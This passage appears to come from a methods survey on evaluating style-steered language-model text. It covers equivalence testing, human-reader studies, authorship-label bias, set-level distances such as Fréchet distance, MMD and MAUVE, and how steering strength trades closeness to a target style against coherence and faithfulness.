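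Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" is a common error, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares compressed models with their originals, ruled it out in its preregistration: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". The standard alternative is an equivalence test, usually the two one-sided tests procedure. The experimenter chooses a margin $m$ before seeing the data, say 10 percentage points, and then runs two tests, each at the 5% level. One must reject a true rate of $0.5 + m$ or higher, and the other must reject a true rate of $0.5 - m$ or lower. The experimenter can say that readers are within $m$ of guessing only if both tests succeed.

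With 50 correct out of 100, the standard error is 5 points. A margin of 10 points is two standard errors, so the claim "within 10 points of guessing" just passes, while "within 5 points" fails. Even if readers really were guessing, the niece would need about 215 independent answers for an 80% chance of establishing the 10-point claim, and about 860 for the 5-point claim.

The result therefore depends heavily on the margin, which has to be justified. *Unveiling the Aromas and Sensory Evaluation of Hakko Sobacha*, which compares two versions of a fermented buckwheat drink, set up its triangle test to ensure that no more than 20% of people could detect a difference. In a two-alternative test, that is the 10-point margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores.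 A d-prime of 0.2 would mean 55.6% correct in a forced choice, so a similar standard for letters would be a margin of 5 to 6 points.

An experimenter can also report the tightest margin the data would support instead of choosing one, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For a forced choice, this margin is 1.645 standard errors plus the result's distance from 50%. A result of 50 out of 100 supports a margin of 8.2 percentage points, and 54 out of 100 supports one of about 12. Readers can then decide whether the margin is tight enough for them.

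Counting ties in the total can hide a preference. *TextSeal* (2026) tests whether people notice a hidden watermark in a model's text. It subtracts the plain text's share of wins from the watermarked text's share, with ties counted in the total, and checks that the difference falls within a margin. Suppose that out of 1,000 comparisons, 800 are ties, 120 favour the genuine letter and 80 favour the steered one. The difference is 4 percentage points, which passes with a margin of 10. But in the 200 comparisons without a tie, readers chose the genuine letter 60% of the time, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. *TextSeal* also tests the non-tied answers separately, as any test that allows ties should.

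### Fine-tuned imitations against trained writers

A much-cited result about human readers concerns closeness, though people could easily mistake it for one about genuineness. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and human writers imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The 28 human writers came from leading American creative-writing programmes, and nearly all were Master of Fine Arts candidates. Each writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a written description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a passage to write, up to 450 words long. They were paid $75 per passage and had no time limit.

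GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, received the same material in a prompt. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage that copy would later imitate. Readers then compared one human and one machine version, in random order. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

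Readers judged writing quality from the two versions alone. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the version that better captured its style and voice.

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Chose AI | Agreement (kappa) | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Chose AI | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
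| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. The study's model estimates that experts chose the AI version 74% of the time, not the 89% (eight readers out of nine) that an odds ratio of 8.16 seems to imply. The ratio counts the same preference twice because it divides the odds of choosing the AI text (74 to 26, or 2.85) by the odds of choosing the human text (26 to 74, or 0.35). The percentages for the prompted condition come from reversing that arithmetic. By this measure, the experts went from choosing the AI version 29% of the time to 74%, which is still a very large change.

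In these comparisons, readers preferred the machine's output to a trained writer's imitation of the author. They never chose between the machine's output and the author's own writing, so the study does not show that a fine-tuned model can pass for Han Kang. The study lacks a ceiling, in the sense used earlier for classifiers. A second genuine passage by the same author could have provided one. If readers had chosen that passage over the human imitation 95% of the time, the machine's 74% would look less impressive.

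The two sides also had different amounts of text to learn from. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompts, and it trained the model to turn a summary into a passage by the author, which was also the test task. The human writers saw 20 excerpts. The result is therefore good evidence of how a model can benefit from a large amount of an author's text, but someone with twenty letters is closer to the prompted condition, which the experts disliked.

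The test also used only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author, each compared with three human versions. The result did not depend on a few exceptional passages, though. The fine-tuned passage won more than half of its style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, with a median win rate of 83%.

The experts may have been judging partly whether a text sounded machine-made. In the prompted condition, the higher a passage scored on Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, the less the experts liked its style. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, for which this relationship largely disappeared. So readers, like the classifiers discussed earlier, might reward any change that makes a text sound human. The same control, a model fitted to a different author, would help to settle this.

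General readers agreed so little that their even split under prompting is hard to interpret. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. These readers' kappa was 0.10, which, with choices split almost evenly, means two readers would agree on about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% if they flipped coins. The two imitations may have been equally good, or these readers may mostly have been unable to judge, and the 51% alone isn't enough to tell which. After fine-tuning, they agreed on about 76% of pairs, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance because 80% of their choices went the same way.

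The companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026), used 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges and took a majority vote for each pair (three experts or five lay judges). For style, the experts chose the human version in 72.0% of pairs when the AI was prompted, and the AI version in 81.1% after fine-tuning. Majority voting explains why 81% is higher than the earlier study's 74%. If three independent readers each choose the AI version 74% of the time, the majority will choose it about 83% of the time. The writers, the number of pairs and most of the agreement figures match the earlier study's, so the expert results are probably the same judgments counted differently and shouldn't be treated as a replication.

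Chakrabarty and Dhillon also say they left the author's own passage out of the comparison because readers could have found it online or remembered it. This problem is worse with the niece. She is the best-qualified reader, but she knows the twenty letters, so she could pick out the genuine one from memory. A fair test would need letters by her aunt that she has never read.

The judges' written reasons are also useful, because only they would reveal when a judge marked down the better imitation out of a preference for easy prose. Lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed and were easy to follow. One objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. Experts wrote more and pointed to particular lines more often.

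### How well people can tell

Readers without special experience are poor at spotting machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time, in six experiments with 4,600 participants. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In a third, on poetry, accuracy was 46.6%, and readers rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. People who use language models for writing every day did much better, and could point to the details that gave the text away. A finding that readers could not tell therefore applies only to the kind of readers tested, and a test on people who rarely see machine text will make the steering look more successful than it is.

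Recognising one person's writing is a separate skill. Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*, tested it on Reddit posts in a format much like ABX. Annotators saw example posts by two authors and decided which of them had written another post. Across 675 questions, each answered by three untrained annotators, people were right 77.6% of the time and an authorship model of that period 84%. The model's result is now dated, but the human figure shows that ordinary readers can do the task moderately well when the text is genuine.

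When machine-rewritten posts replaced genuine ones, the annotators scored 63.4% and the model 62.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Chance-adjusted agreement among the annotators was only 0.23. Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch suggested repeating the exercise with experts such as forensic linguists.

Low agreement persists in newer work. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (November 2026), Li, Xu and colleagues rewrote students' forum posts so that they kept a general student style but no longer identified the student. Raters saw an original post with two rewrites and chose the one that sounded more as if the same person had written it, or called them equal. The new method's rewrites won 71.3%, 66.5% and 67.1% of judgments against three rivals. Some rivals' outputs contained leftovers such as "[Your Name]", which could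 have given them away. Without those items, the first two figures fell to 65.7% and 61.7%, so part of the lead came from a cue unrelated to style.

Krippendorff's alpha for these raters was 0.103, not far above chance. Li and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.303, because they argue that alpha understates agreement when one option wins at a similar rate on nearly every item. Their argument has some merit. If every rater independently chose the new method 70% of the time on every item, two raters would agree on 58% of items and alpha would be near zero, yet the overall preference for the method would be real. But the verdict on any single item would be unreliable. A test like this can rank two steering methods, but the niece couldn't use it to decide whether to send a particular letter. Agreement did rise a little as the stylistic gap between the two rewrites grew, which fits with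 the many "both" answers that Jangra and colleagues got from their annotators on model-written pairs.

### Authorship labels

Readers judge a text differently depending on who they are told wrote it. *The human-authorship halo* measured this effect with 556 people and 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in many styles. For each style, people chose between Queneau's version, in English translation, and one by GPT-4. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. The texts were the same throughout, so the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels was due to the labels alone.

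That is larger than many of the differences between steering methods discussed so far. An exercise that bans the letter "e" suggests that labels matter less when readers can check the answer. GPT-4 broke the rule nine times, and people chose its version less often when it was labelled as Queneau's (6 of 33) than when it was labelled as GPT-4's (12 of 31), though these are small numbers. Readers can't use counting to check whether a written letter sounds like somebody's aunt.

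Language models showed the same bias more strongly, with a shift of 34.3 points. The niece should therefore blind a judge model too, and make sure that no file name or heading in the prompt reveals which letter is which.

Readers can still suspect that a letter is fake when the labels are removed. Readers who are asked "Which of these is genuine?" learn that one letter is a fake, and may then look for signs of a machine and pay less attention to the aunt's voice. In the unlabelled condition of *The human-authorship halo*, neither the instructions nor the screen mentioned AI. The niece could also avoid mentioning AI when she asks about closeness, and ask a separate group about genuineness.

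### Choosing the readers

Since readers vary so much, it makes sense to keep only those who judge well. Food scientists do this routinely. In *Application of Sensory Evaluation to Understand Fresh Apple Cultivar Acceptance in Kazakhstan*, 28 people took a triangle test with a known answer, and the researchers dropped the one person who failed. Li and colleagues mixed three attention checks into each rater's 30 items and excluded anyone who failed one. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or who had AI write their explanations.

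Checks like the last two seem harmless because they only remove people who are not reading. A skill test whose answer key is the experimenter's own opinion about which text is closer to the examples also removes careful readers who disagree. Agreement among the remaining readers will then go up, and the steering's score may too, but neither increase shows whether the experimenter's reading of the examples is right.

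Basing the answer key on authorship helps, because who wrote a letter is a fact, but the choice of test items can still favour one reading of the target. Suppose the niece screens readers with her aunt's garden letters and a neighbour's business letters. Readers who pay attention only to the subject will pass. If she instead uses her aunt's letter about a train journey and a neighbour's garden letters, those readers will fail, leaving those who judge by voice. That panel is good if she wants letters in her aunt's voice, but if she wants more garden letters, she has excluded the readers who understood what she wanted.

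The twenty letters leave open how to interpret the target, so choosing readers means choosing an interpretation, and it is better to do this openly. The niece can state which interpretation she is testing, publish the screening items, and report results for all readers as well as for those who passed. If steering wins only among readers who passed, the result depends on her interpretation. She could also ask readers who fail why they answered as they did, since "too long" and "she never wrote about trains" are very different reasons.

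Luck also affects who passes a short screen. A guesser passes a single triangle test one time in three. A screen of eight forced-choice pairs with a pass mark of seven lets through only 3.5% of guessers, but it also rejects nearly two thirds of readers who are right 75% of the time. Screening scores will overstate the accuracy of the readers who pass, so it has to be measured on new pairs.

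## Comparing whole sets of outputs with the examples

Readers, judge models and most classifiers score one letter at a time or choose between a few. Suppose the niece asks for twenty new letters and gets the same excellent letter twenty times. Each copy passes, but nobody would believe that her aunt had written the set. A set-level metric can catch this because it compares all the outputs with all the examples at once.

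Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, created this failure by replacing more and more of a set of 3,000 web texts with copies of a single text. They tracked two scores that researchers often report for generated text. Token entropy, which measures the variety of words within each text, barely changed. Generative perplexity, which measures how improbable a fixed language model finds each text, fell from 14.1 to 8.9, which is supposed to be an improvement. Both scores are averages over single texts, so neither measures how much the texts differ from one another. The distance they propose, which compares the whole set with 3,000 other real texts, rose sharply.

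Steering can also make outputs more alike. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered two models toward four kinds of bad answer, such as flattering the user or contradicting a source document, at ten strengths. They measured variety across a set by compressing its texts together, since texts that share phrases compress better. Variety fell as the strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and target, with correlations as strong as −0.93. Vocabulary variety within single texts fell less consistently, and for two targets it hardly changed. These correlations measure how steadily variety fell, not how far, so the size of the loss is less certain than its direction.

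They also trained detectors on the steered answers and tested them on real ones. For two of the targets, the detectors tended to do worse when a judge model had rated the steered answers closer to the target (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). Loss of variety may not be the only reason, because stronger steering also made the answers less coherent. The niece could run a similar test by training a classifier to tell steered letters from the neighbours' letters, then checking whether it recognises her aunt's real ones. The classifier would learn very little from twenty near-identical letters.

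*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), however, steered models to write text in low-resource languages and found that steering generally increased variety when the prompt contained no examples, especially for smaller models. This may be because the unsteered models were already repetitive. So the niece has to measure the range of letters and can't assume that steering will narrow it.

### Overshoot

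Outputs can also be too much like the target. Suppose the aunt writes long sentences. In five of her letters the average sentence has 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 words, while her neighbours' letters average 12 words with the same spread. If both groups follow bell curves and the classifier sees equal numbers of each, the best classifier for this single feature computes

$$\log \frac{P(\text{aunt} \mid x)}{P(\text{neighbour} \mid x)} = x - 16$$

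where $x$ is the letter's average sentence length. A typical letter of hers, at 20 words, gets a log-odds of 4, or a 98% probability of being hers. A steered letter at 30 words gets 14, which is a probability of more than 99.999%. She never wrote such a letter, but the classifier is surer of it than of anything she did write. This is overshoot: the output is more typical of the target than the genuine exemplars are.

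Steering can easily overshoot, because raising the steering strength keeps pushing the whole set of outputs in one direction, even past the aunt's average. An evaluator who picks the strength with the highest classifier score will therefore tend to choose one that overshoots.

A two-sided distance penalises a miss in either direction. The simplest is the difference between the average of the outputs and the average of the exemplars, which is zero when the outputs average 20 words and grows as their average moves away from 20. But it doesn't detect a loss of variety. Suppose steering produces letters with averages of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 words. Their mean matches that of the exemplars, but their spread is half as large. The classifier also gives both sets the same average log-odds, 4.

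### The Fréchet distance

A distance between whole distributions can detect the narrower spread. For a single feature, Kornhardt and colleagues give the formula for the squared Wasserstein distance:

$$W^2 = \int_0^1 \bigl(Q_P(s) - Q_Q(s)\bigr)^2 \, ds$$

Here $Q_P(s)$ is the value below which a share $s$ of the exemplars lies, and $Q_Q(s)$ is the same for the outputs. With five letters in each set, this means sorting both sets and comparing them rank by rank. The differences are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 words, so the mean of their squares is 10/5 = 2.

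The Fréchet distance applies the same idea to embeddings by assuming that each set follows a bell curve in many dimensions:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

The program embeds every text, then computes the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set. The covariance matrix records how much the texts vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. For a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_P - \mu_Q)^2 + (\sigma_P - \sigma_Q)^2$. Her letters have a standard deviation of 2.83 words and the steered ones 1.41, so the distance is again 2.

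A set with the right spread but a mean that is 1.41 words too high would also score 2. A wrong mean calls for a different steering strength, but a narrow spread may not, so the mean and spread terms of the distance are worth reporting separately.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, so it can be zero for two sets whose distributions have different shapes. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, proposed the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It is the largest difference between the average values that any function from a certain family takes on the two sets. In practice, the program compares texts in pairs with a similarity function, the kernel:

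$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)]$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two exemplars, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two outputs. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. If the kernel is the product of the two values, MMD reduces to the distance between the means and misses the narrow spread. A Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/(2\ell^2)}$, can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. A usual choice for the width $\ell$, according to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), is the median distance between all pairs of observations, which is 2 words for these ten letters.

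With that width, the average similarity is 0.29 among her letters, 0.61 among the steered letters, and 0.48 between the two sets, which gives a squared MMD of −0.07. A squared distance can't be negative, but the standard estimate is unbiased, so it sometimes falls below zero by chance when the true value is small. For bell curves with these means and spreads, the true value is 0.085, which five letters on each side are too few to show.

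The three averages are more informative than their combination here because they show that the steered letters are about twice as similar to one another as her letters are. The niece needs to know about this loss of variety.

Evaluators usually run a permutation test, which *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes, to decide whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce. The test pools the letters, then many times relabels them at random as genuine or steered and recomputes the MMD. If the real labels give a larger MMD than 95% of the random relabelings, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

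### A classifier as a test

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) proposes a simpler method. The evaluator trains a classifier to tell genuine texts from steered ones, then measures its accuracy on texts held out from training. Accuracy would be about 50% if both sets came from the same source, so a clearly higher figure shows that they differ. Unlike the classifiers that compared the aunt with her neighbours, this one compares the exemplars with the outputs, so accuracy near 50% suggests that the steering worked, provided the classifier is capable of finding differences.

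Comparing whole sets of outputs with the examples can catch loss of variety and overshoot without anyone naming a feature in advance. But the comparison may separate the sets by something trivial, such as a date at the top of every genuine letter, and then a perfect score is not evidence about style.

The method also leaves less data for the test, because the texts used to train the classifier can't count toward its accuracy. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls it unsuitable for small data sets for this reason. With twenty genuine and twenty steered letters, training on half of each leaves twenty for the test. A classifier that guesses gets 14 or more of them right 5.8% of the time, and 15 or more 2.1% of the time. The trained classifier therefore needs 15 right, or 75%, to show a difference at the 5% level, after learning from only ten letters of each kind.

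### MAUVE and its clusters

For open-ended text, a popular set-level metric is the one that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE*. It embeds every text with a language model, pools both sets, and sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar texts. It then counts what share of each set falls into each cluster. Call these shares $p$ for the human texts and $q$ for the generated ones. For each $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the program mixes them into $r_\lambda = \lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$ and computes the point

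$$\left(e^{-s\,\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, r_\lambda)},\; e^{-s\,\text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, r_\lambda)}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of shares differs from another, and $s$ is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the curve that the points trace as $\lambda$ varies. It is 1 when the shares are identical and gets closer to 0 as they diverge.

The score depends on what the clusters capture. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) tested this in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* with 5,000 human-written web articles, keeping half as the reference and altering the other half. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the score, and these texts scored closer to human writing than GPT-2's output did. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. Shuffling the words,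 or deleting all the common function words, had a very large effect.

Pimentel and colleagues also found that a text's cluster predicted its author with reasonable accuracy when they formed the clusters from a collection in which authorship was a main difference between the texts, but not when they formed them from general web text. If the niece runs MAUVE on her aunt's letters and the steered ones, the clusters may well separate letters about roses from letters about the weather. MAUVE would then measure whether the model writes about roses as often as her aunt did.

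This is a reason not to use MAUVE's default settings for style, though the clusters are also why MAUVE works. Pimentel and colleagues found that several older divergences, when computed on clusters, agreed with human ratings about as well as MAUVE's own divergence, and two agreed slightly better. The ratings were of the general quality of eight versions of GPT-2, a much weaker model than current ones.

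Another weakness of the default embedding is that it uses only the model's internal state at the last token. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced words near the beginning of texts with random ones, MAUVE did not detect the change. An evaluator can reduce both problems by supplying style embeddings, which the MAUVE software accepts, although the classifier evidence showed that these are partly confounded with topic.

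### Precision and recall

Each of these metrics produces one number. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argues that one number can't distinguish the different ways a generator fails, and proposes using two. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines precision for images as the probability that a generated image falls within the region real images occupy, and recall as the probability that a real image falls within the region generated images occupy.

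For one feature, the region can be the range from the lowest value to the highest. The steered letters' averages of 18 to 22 words all fall within the aunt's range of 16 to 24, so precision is 100%. Only three of her five letters fall within the steered letters' range, so recall is 60%. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) describes the same pattern for a model that leaves out some kinds of item found in the real data. A model that adds a kind not found in the real data has full recall and reduced precision.

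The next table compares three invented sets of steered letters with the aunt's five letters. The kernel width is 2 words throughout.

| Average sentence lengths of the steered letters | Average log-odds (genuine: 4) | Fréchet distance | Squared MMD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 4 | 2 | −0.07 | 100% | 60% |
| 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 | 14 | 100 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
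| 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 | 8 | 24 | 0.58 | 100% | 20% |

The classifier scores the last two sets above the genuine letters. The Fréchet distance and MMD rank those two sets in opposite orders because only the Fréchet distance grows without limit as the means move apart.

The weight given to recall should depend on what the niece wants. Precision is enough if she needs one letter to read aloud at a birthday, but if she wants a year of letters, low recall means they will soon sound alike.

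Copied outputs also score well on these metrics. A system that returned the exemplars word for word would get a Fréchet distance of zero, with precision and recall of 100%. A set-level score therefore needs to be computed against exemplars that weren't used for steering and reported with a measure of copied wording.

### What five or twenty letters can support

The niece has far less text than researchers use with these metrics. In their documentation for MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand texts on each side, and they used 5,000 themselves. They warn that smaller sets score too high. Their demonstration, which uses 100 Amazon reviews by people and 100 by GPT-2 to save time, gives a score of 0.9917 out of 1. Kornhardt and colleagues found MAUVE still unstable at 5,000 texts, and they recommend 5,000 for their own metric. The upper limit they prove for their metric's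 error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of texts, so halving that limit takes sixteen times as many.

MAUVE usually uses a tenth as many clusters as there are texts, so twenty letters get two clusters. In the sentence-length example, two clusters would split the ten letters at around 20 words per sentence. Each cluster would contain as many genuine letters as steered ones, so MAUVE would give the narrow set the maximum score of 1.

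The Fréchet distance has a similar problem with covariances. An embedding from GPT-2 Large has 1,280 dimensions, so its covariance matrix contains 819,840 separate numbers. Twenty letters vary in at most 19 directions, so the estimated variance in every other direction is zero. Even the means are unreliable. For two independent sets of $n$ texts from the same source, the squared distance between their means is on average $2/n$ times the total variance of the embedding. With ten letters in each set, that is a fifth of the variance, although the true distance is zero.

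A permutation test remains valid for small sets, but it may be unable to detect any difference. Six letters, three genuine and three steered, can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 10%. With four of each, there are 35 divisions and the smallest p-value is 2.9%. Four is therefore the minimum for significance at the 5% level with equal groups, but it is far too few for a reliable result. If sentence lengths follow a bell curve in both sets, a standard test for equal spread would detect a halved spread about 21% of the time with five letters on each side and about 83% of the time with twenty. Those figures assume that the evaluator already knows to look at sentence length, whereas an evaluator using an embedding with hundreds of dimensions doesn't know in advance which differences to test for.

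A baseline from genuine texts makes the scores easier to interpret. Kornhardt and colleagues compared real web text with other real web text and got 2.07, not zero, while the best generator in their main comparison got 19. Pimentel and colleagues got their baseline by comparing the two unaltered halves of their 5,000 articles. The niece could split the twenty letters at random into two groups of ten, compute the distance between them, and repeat this a thousand times to see how far apart two sets of ten genuine letters usually are. She could then compare ten steered letters with ten genuine ones, keeping the sizes the same because the distance depends on them. If the steered letters fall within the usual range, they may be good, or the metric may be too insensitive at this size. She can check by also scoring ten of the neighbours' letters. If these fall within the range as well, the metric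 isn't usable.

The splits all reuse the same twenty letters, so this baseline can't show how a letter on a new subject would score. Someone evaluating a steering method, rather than one person's letters, can do better by computing the distance for each of a hundred authors and averaging the results, since much of the noise in the separate distances will cancel.

### Six models and a hundred reviewers

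Gupta and Ishihara had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, which shows what sets of outputs look like when models get only a few examples. Each model wrote four reviews per person, using two prompts with each of two groups of three examples, for a total of 2,400 reviews.

The table shows the average distance, in the style embedding, between a generated review and its three examples. The last two columns show phrase overlap, which is the largest share of three-word sequences that a generated sentence has in common with an example sentence for each author, averaged over authors. The human figure comes from comparing one half of a person's reviews with the other half.

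| Writer | Distance from examples | Phrase overlap, simple prompt | Phrase overlap, copying forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.197 | 0.33 | n/a |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.458 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Only Gemini got below 0.371, the average distance between two unrelated reviewers. The 0.197 is a generous target because it covers all the reviewers in the collection, while the six reviews chosen for each of the 100 people were only 0.131 apart. But Gupta and Ishihara picked the six nearest to each person's average, so another real review by the same person would probably be a little further away.

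The target for phrase overlap is the human level of about 0.33, and outputs can miss it in either direction. The reviewers do repeat themselves, but Gemini repeated their phrases almost three times as much as they did. GPT 5.2 Pro and Grok under the stricter prompt had less than a third of the human overlap, so they failed to reproduce phrases that these reviewers habitually use. A rule that treats more overlap as more copying would still give them the best marks.

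Gupta and Ishihara also plotted the reviews on two-dimensional maps that keep neighbouring embeddings close together. For four of the models, the generated reviews lay mostly apart from the human ones. Some of Claude's reviews lay near those of the authors it was imitating, and Gemini's often fell within or next to the right author's cluster. On a map of all the sources, the reviews by Grok and DeepSeek formed compact clusters, while those by the other four models spread about as widely as the human reviews. This suggests that Grok and DeepSeek wrote in much the same way whoever they were imitating. But such maps can shrink or stretch clusters, so the average distance between the embeddings of each model's reviews would be stronger evidence.

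Their classifier for telling the seven sources apart works like a two-sample test. They put each reviewer's texts in either the training or the test portion, never both, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a person. It was equally accurate with word counts and with style embeddings. The words that mattered most were mainly contractions such as "I've" and "it's", and several appear twice in the list. That would happen if some sources used curly apostrophes and others straight ones. If so, the classifier is partly detecting differences in typography, which the niece could remove from her own comparison by standardising the punctuation first.

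Gupta and Ishihara also examined why some people were easier to imitate. They noted that a predictor and a score could correlate partly because they were computed in the same embedding, so they used three other measures of topic similarity, based on meaning, weighted vocabulary and shared words. These measures did not predict success consistently across models.

The measure of how consistent a person's reviews were, which did predict success, appears to come from the scoring embedding itself. The overlap is a matter of arithmetic. Let $g$ be the embedding of a generated review, $x_1, x_2, x_3$ the embeddings of the three examples, and $\bar{x}$ their average. Once every vector has length 1, the average cosine distance is

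$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} d(g, x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

The last term depends only on how scattered the examples are, so an inconsistent reviewer gets a larger distance even if the model matches the average equally well. The term is a third of the average distance between the examples, or about 0.03 for the most consistent reviewer and 0.05 for the least. That 0.02 difference is small compared with distances of 0.3 to 0.5, so consistency may still make imitation easier. Measuring consistency in a second embedding, as they did for topic, would show how much of the correlation remains.

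## Weighing closeness to the target against coherence and content

Choosing a steering strength requires scoring coherence and content as well as closeness to the target, because the strength that brings letters closest to the aunt's may also make them lose coherence or content. We therefore learn little about a steering method from one score at one strength.

### Why more steering helps and then hurts

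A steering vector makes some words more likely and others less likely. Suppose the model is thanking a neighbour for a ladder, has written "Thank you for the" and is choosing between "ladder", "lovely" and "dear". "Ladder" fits the request, and the aunt often uses the other two words. Before steering, their scores are 4, 2 and 0. The model converts scores to probabilities with the exponential formula given earlier for classifiers. Steering at strength $\alpha$ leaves the score of "ladder" unchanged and adds $\alpha$ to "lovely" and $1.5\alpha$ to "dear".

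| Strength | "ladder" | "lovely" | "dear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 4 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 12% | 88% |

At a strength of 2, the letter sounds more like her and still has a good chance of mentioning the ladder. At 4, that chance is almost gone. At 8, the model nearly always writes "dear", and because the program adds the vector at every word, the model will probably write "dear" again immediately. In a real model, the vector passes through many more layers, so the effect is less regular.

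Part of the damage may come from adding the same amount at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how much an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations at each token. The changes were large at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences, and tiny at others. When they varied the steering strength across tokens in the same way, single-layer steering worked better than it did with a constant strength, at the same level of coherence.

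In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) studied how steering damages summaries of conversations, news stories and scientific papers. They steered 13 models toward a topic, a sentiment, toxic language, or simpler or more complex wording. At high strengths, the models made up facts that suited the target, and at even higher strengths they repeated words associated with it.

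One of the news stories was about Finnair, which people had criticised on social media over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. A small model summarised the story correctly without steering. When steered toward positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The sentence is fluent and has the right sentiment, so only a check against the article would catch the mistake. Steering for sentiment caused more false claims like this than steering for readability did, which is mildly encouraging for anyone steering toward a writing style.

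Braun and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each steering strength, on scales from 0 to 1. These are some of the ratings for steering toward simple wording. The last column is computed automatically and gives the share of neighbouring word pairs that are distinct, which falls when a text repeats itself.

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Distinct word pairs |
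|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

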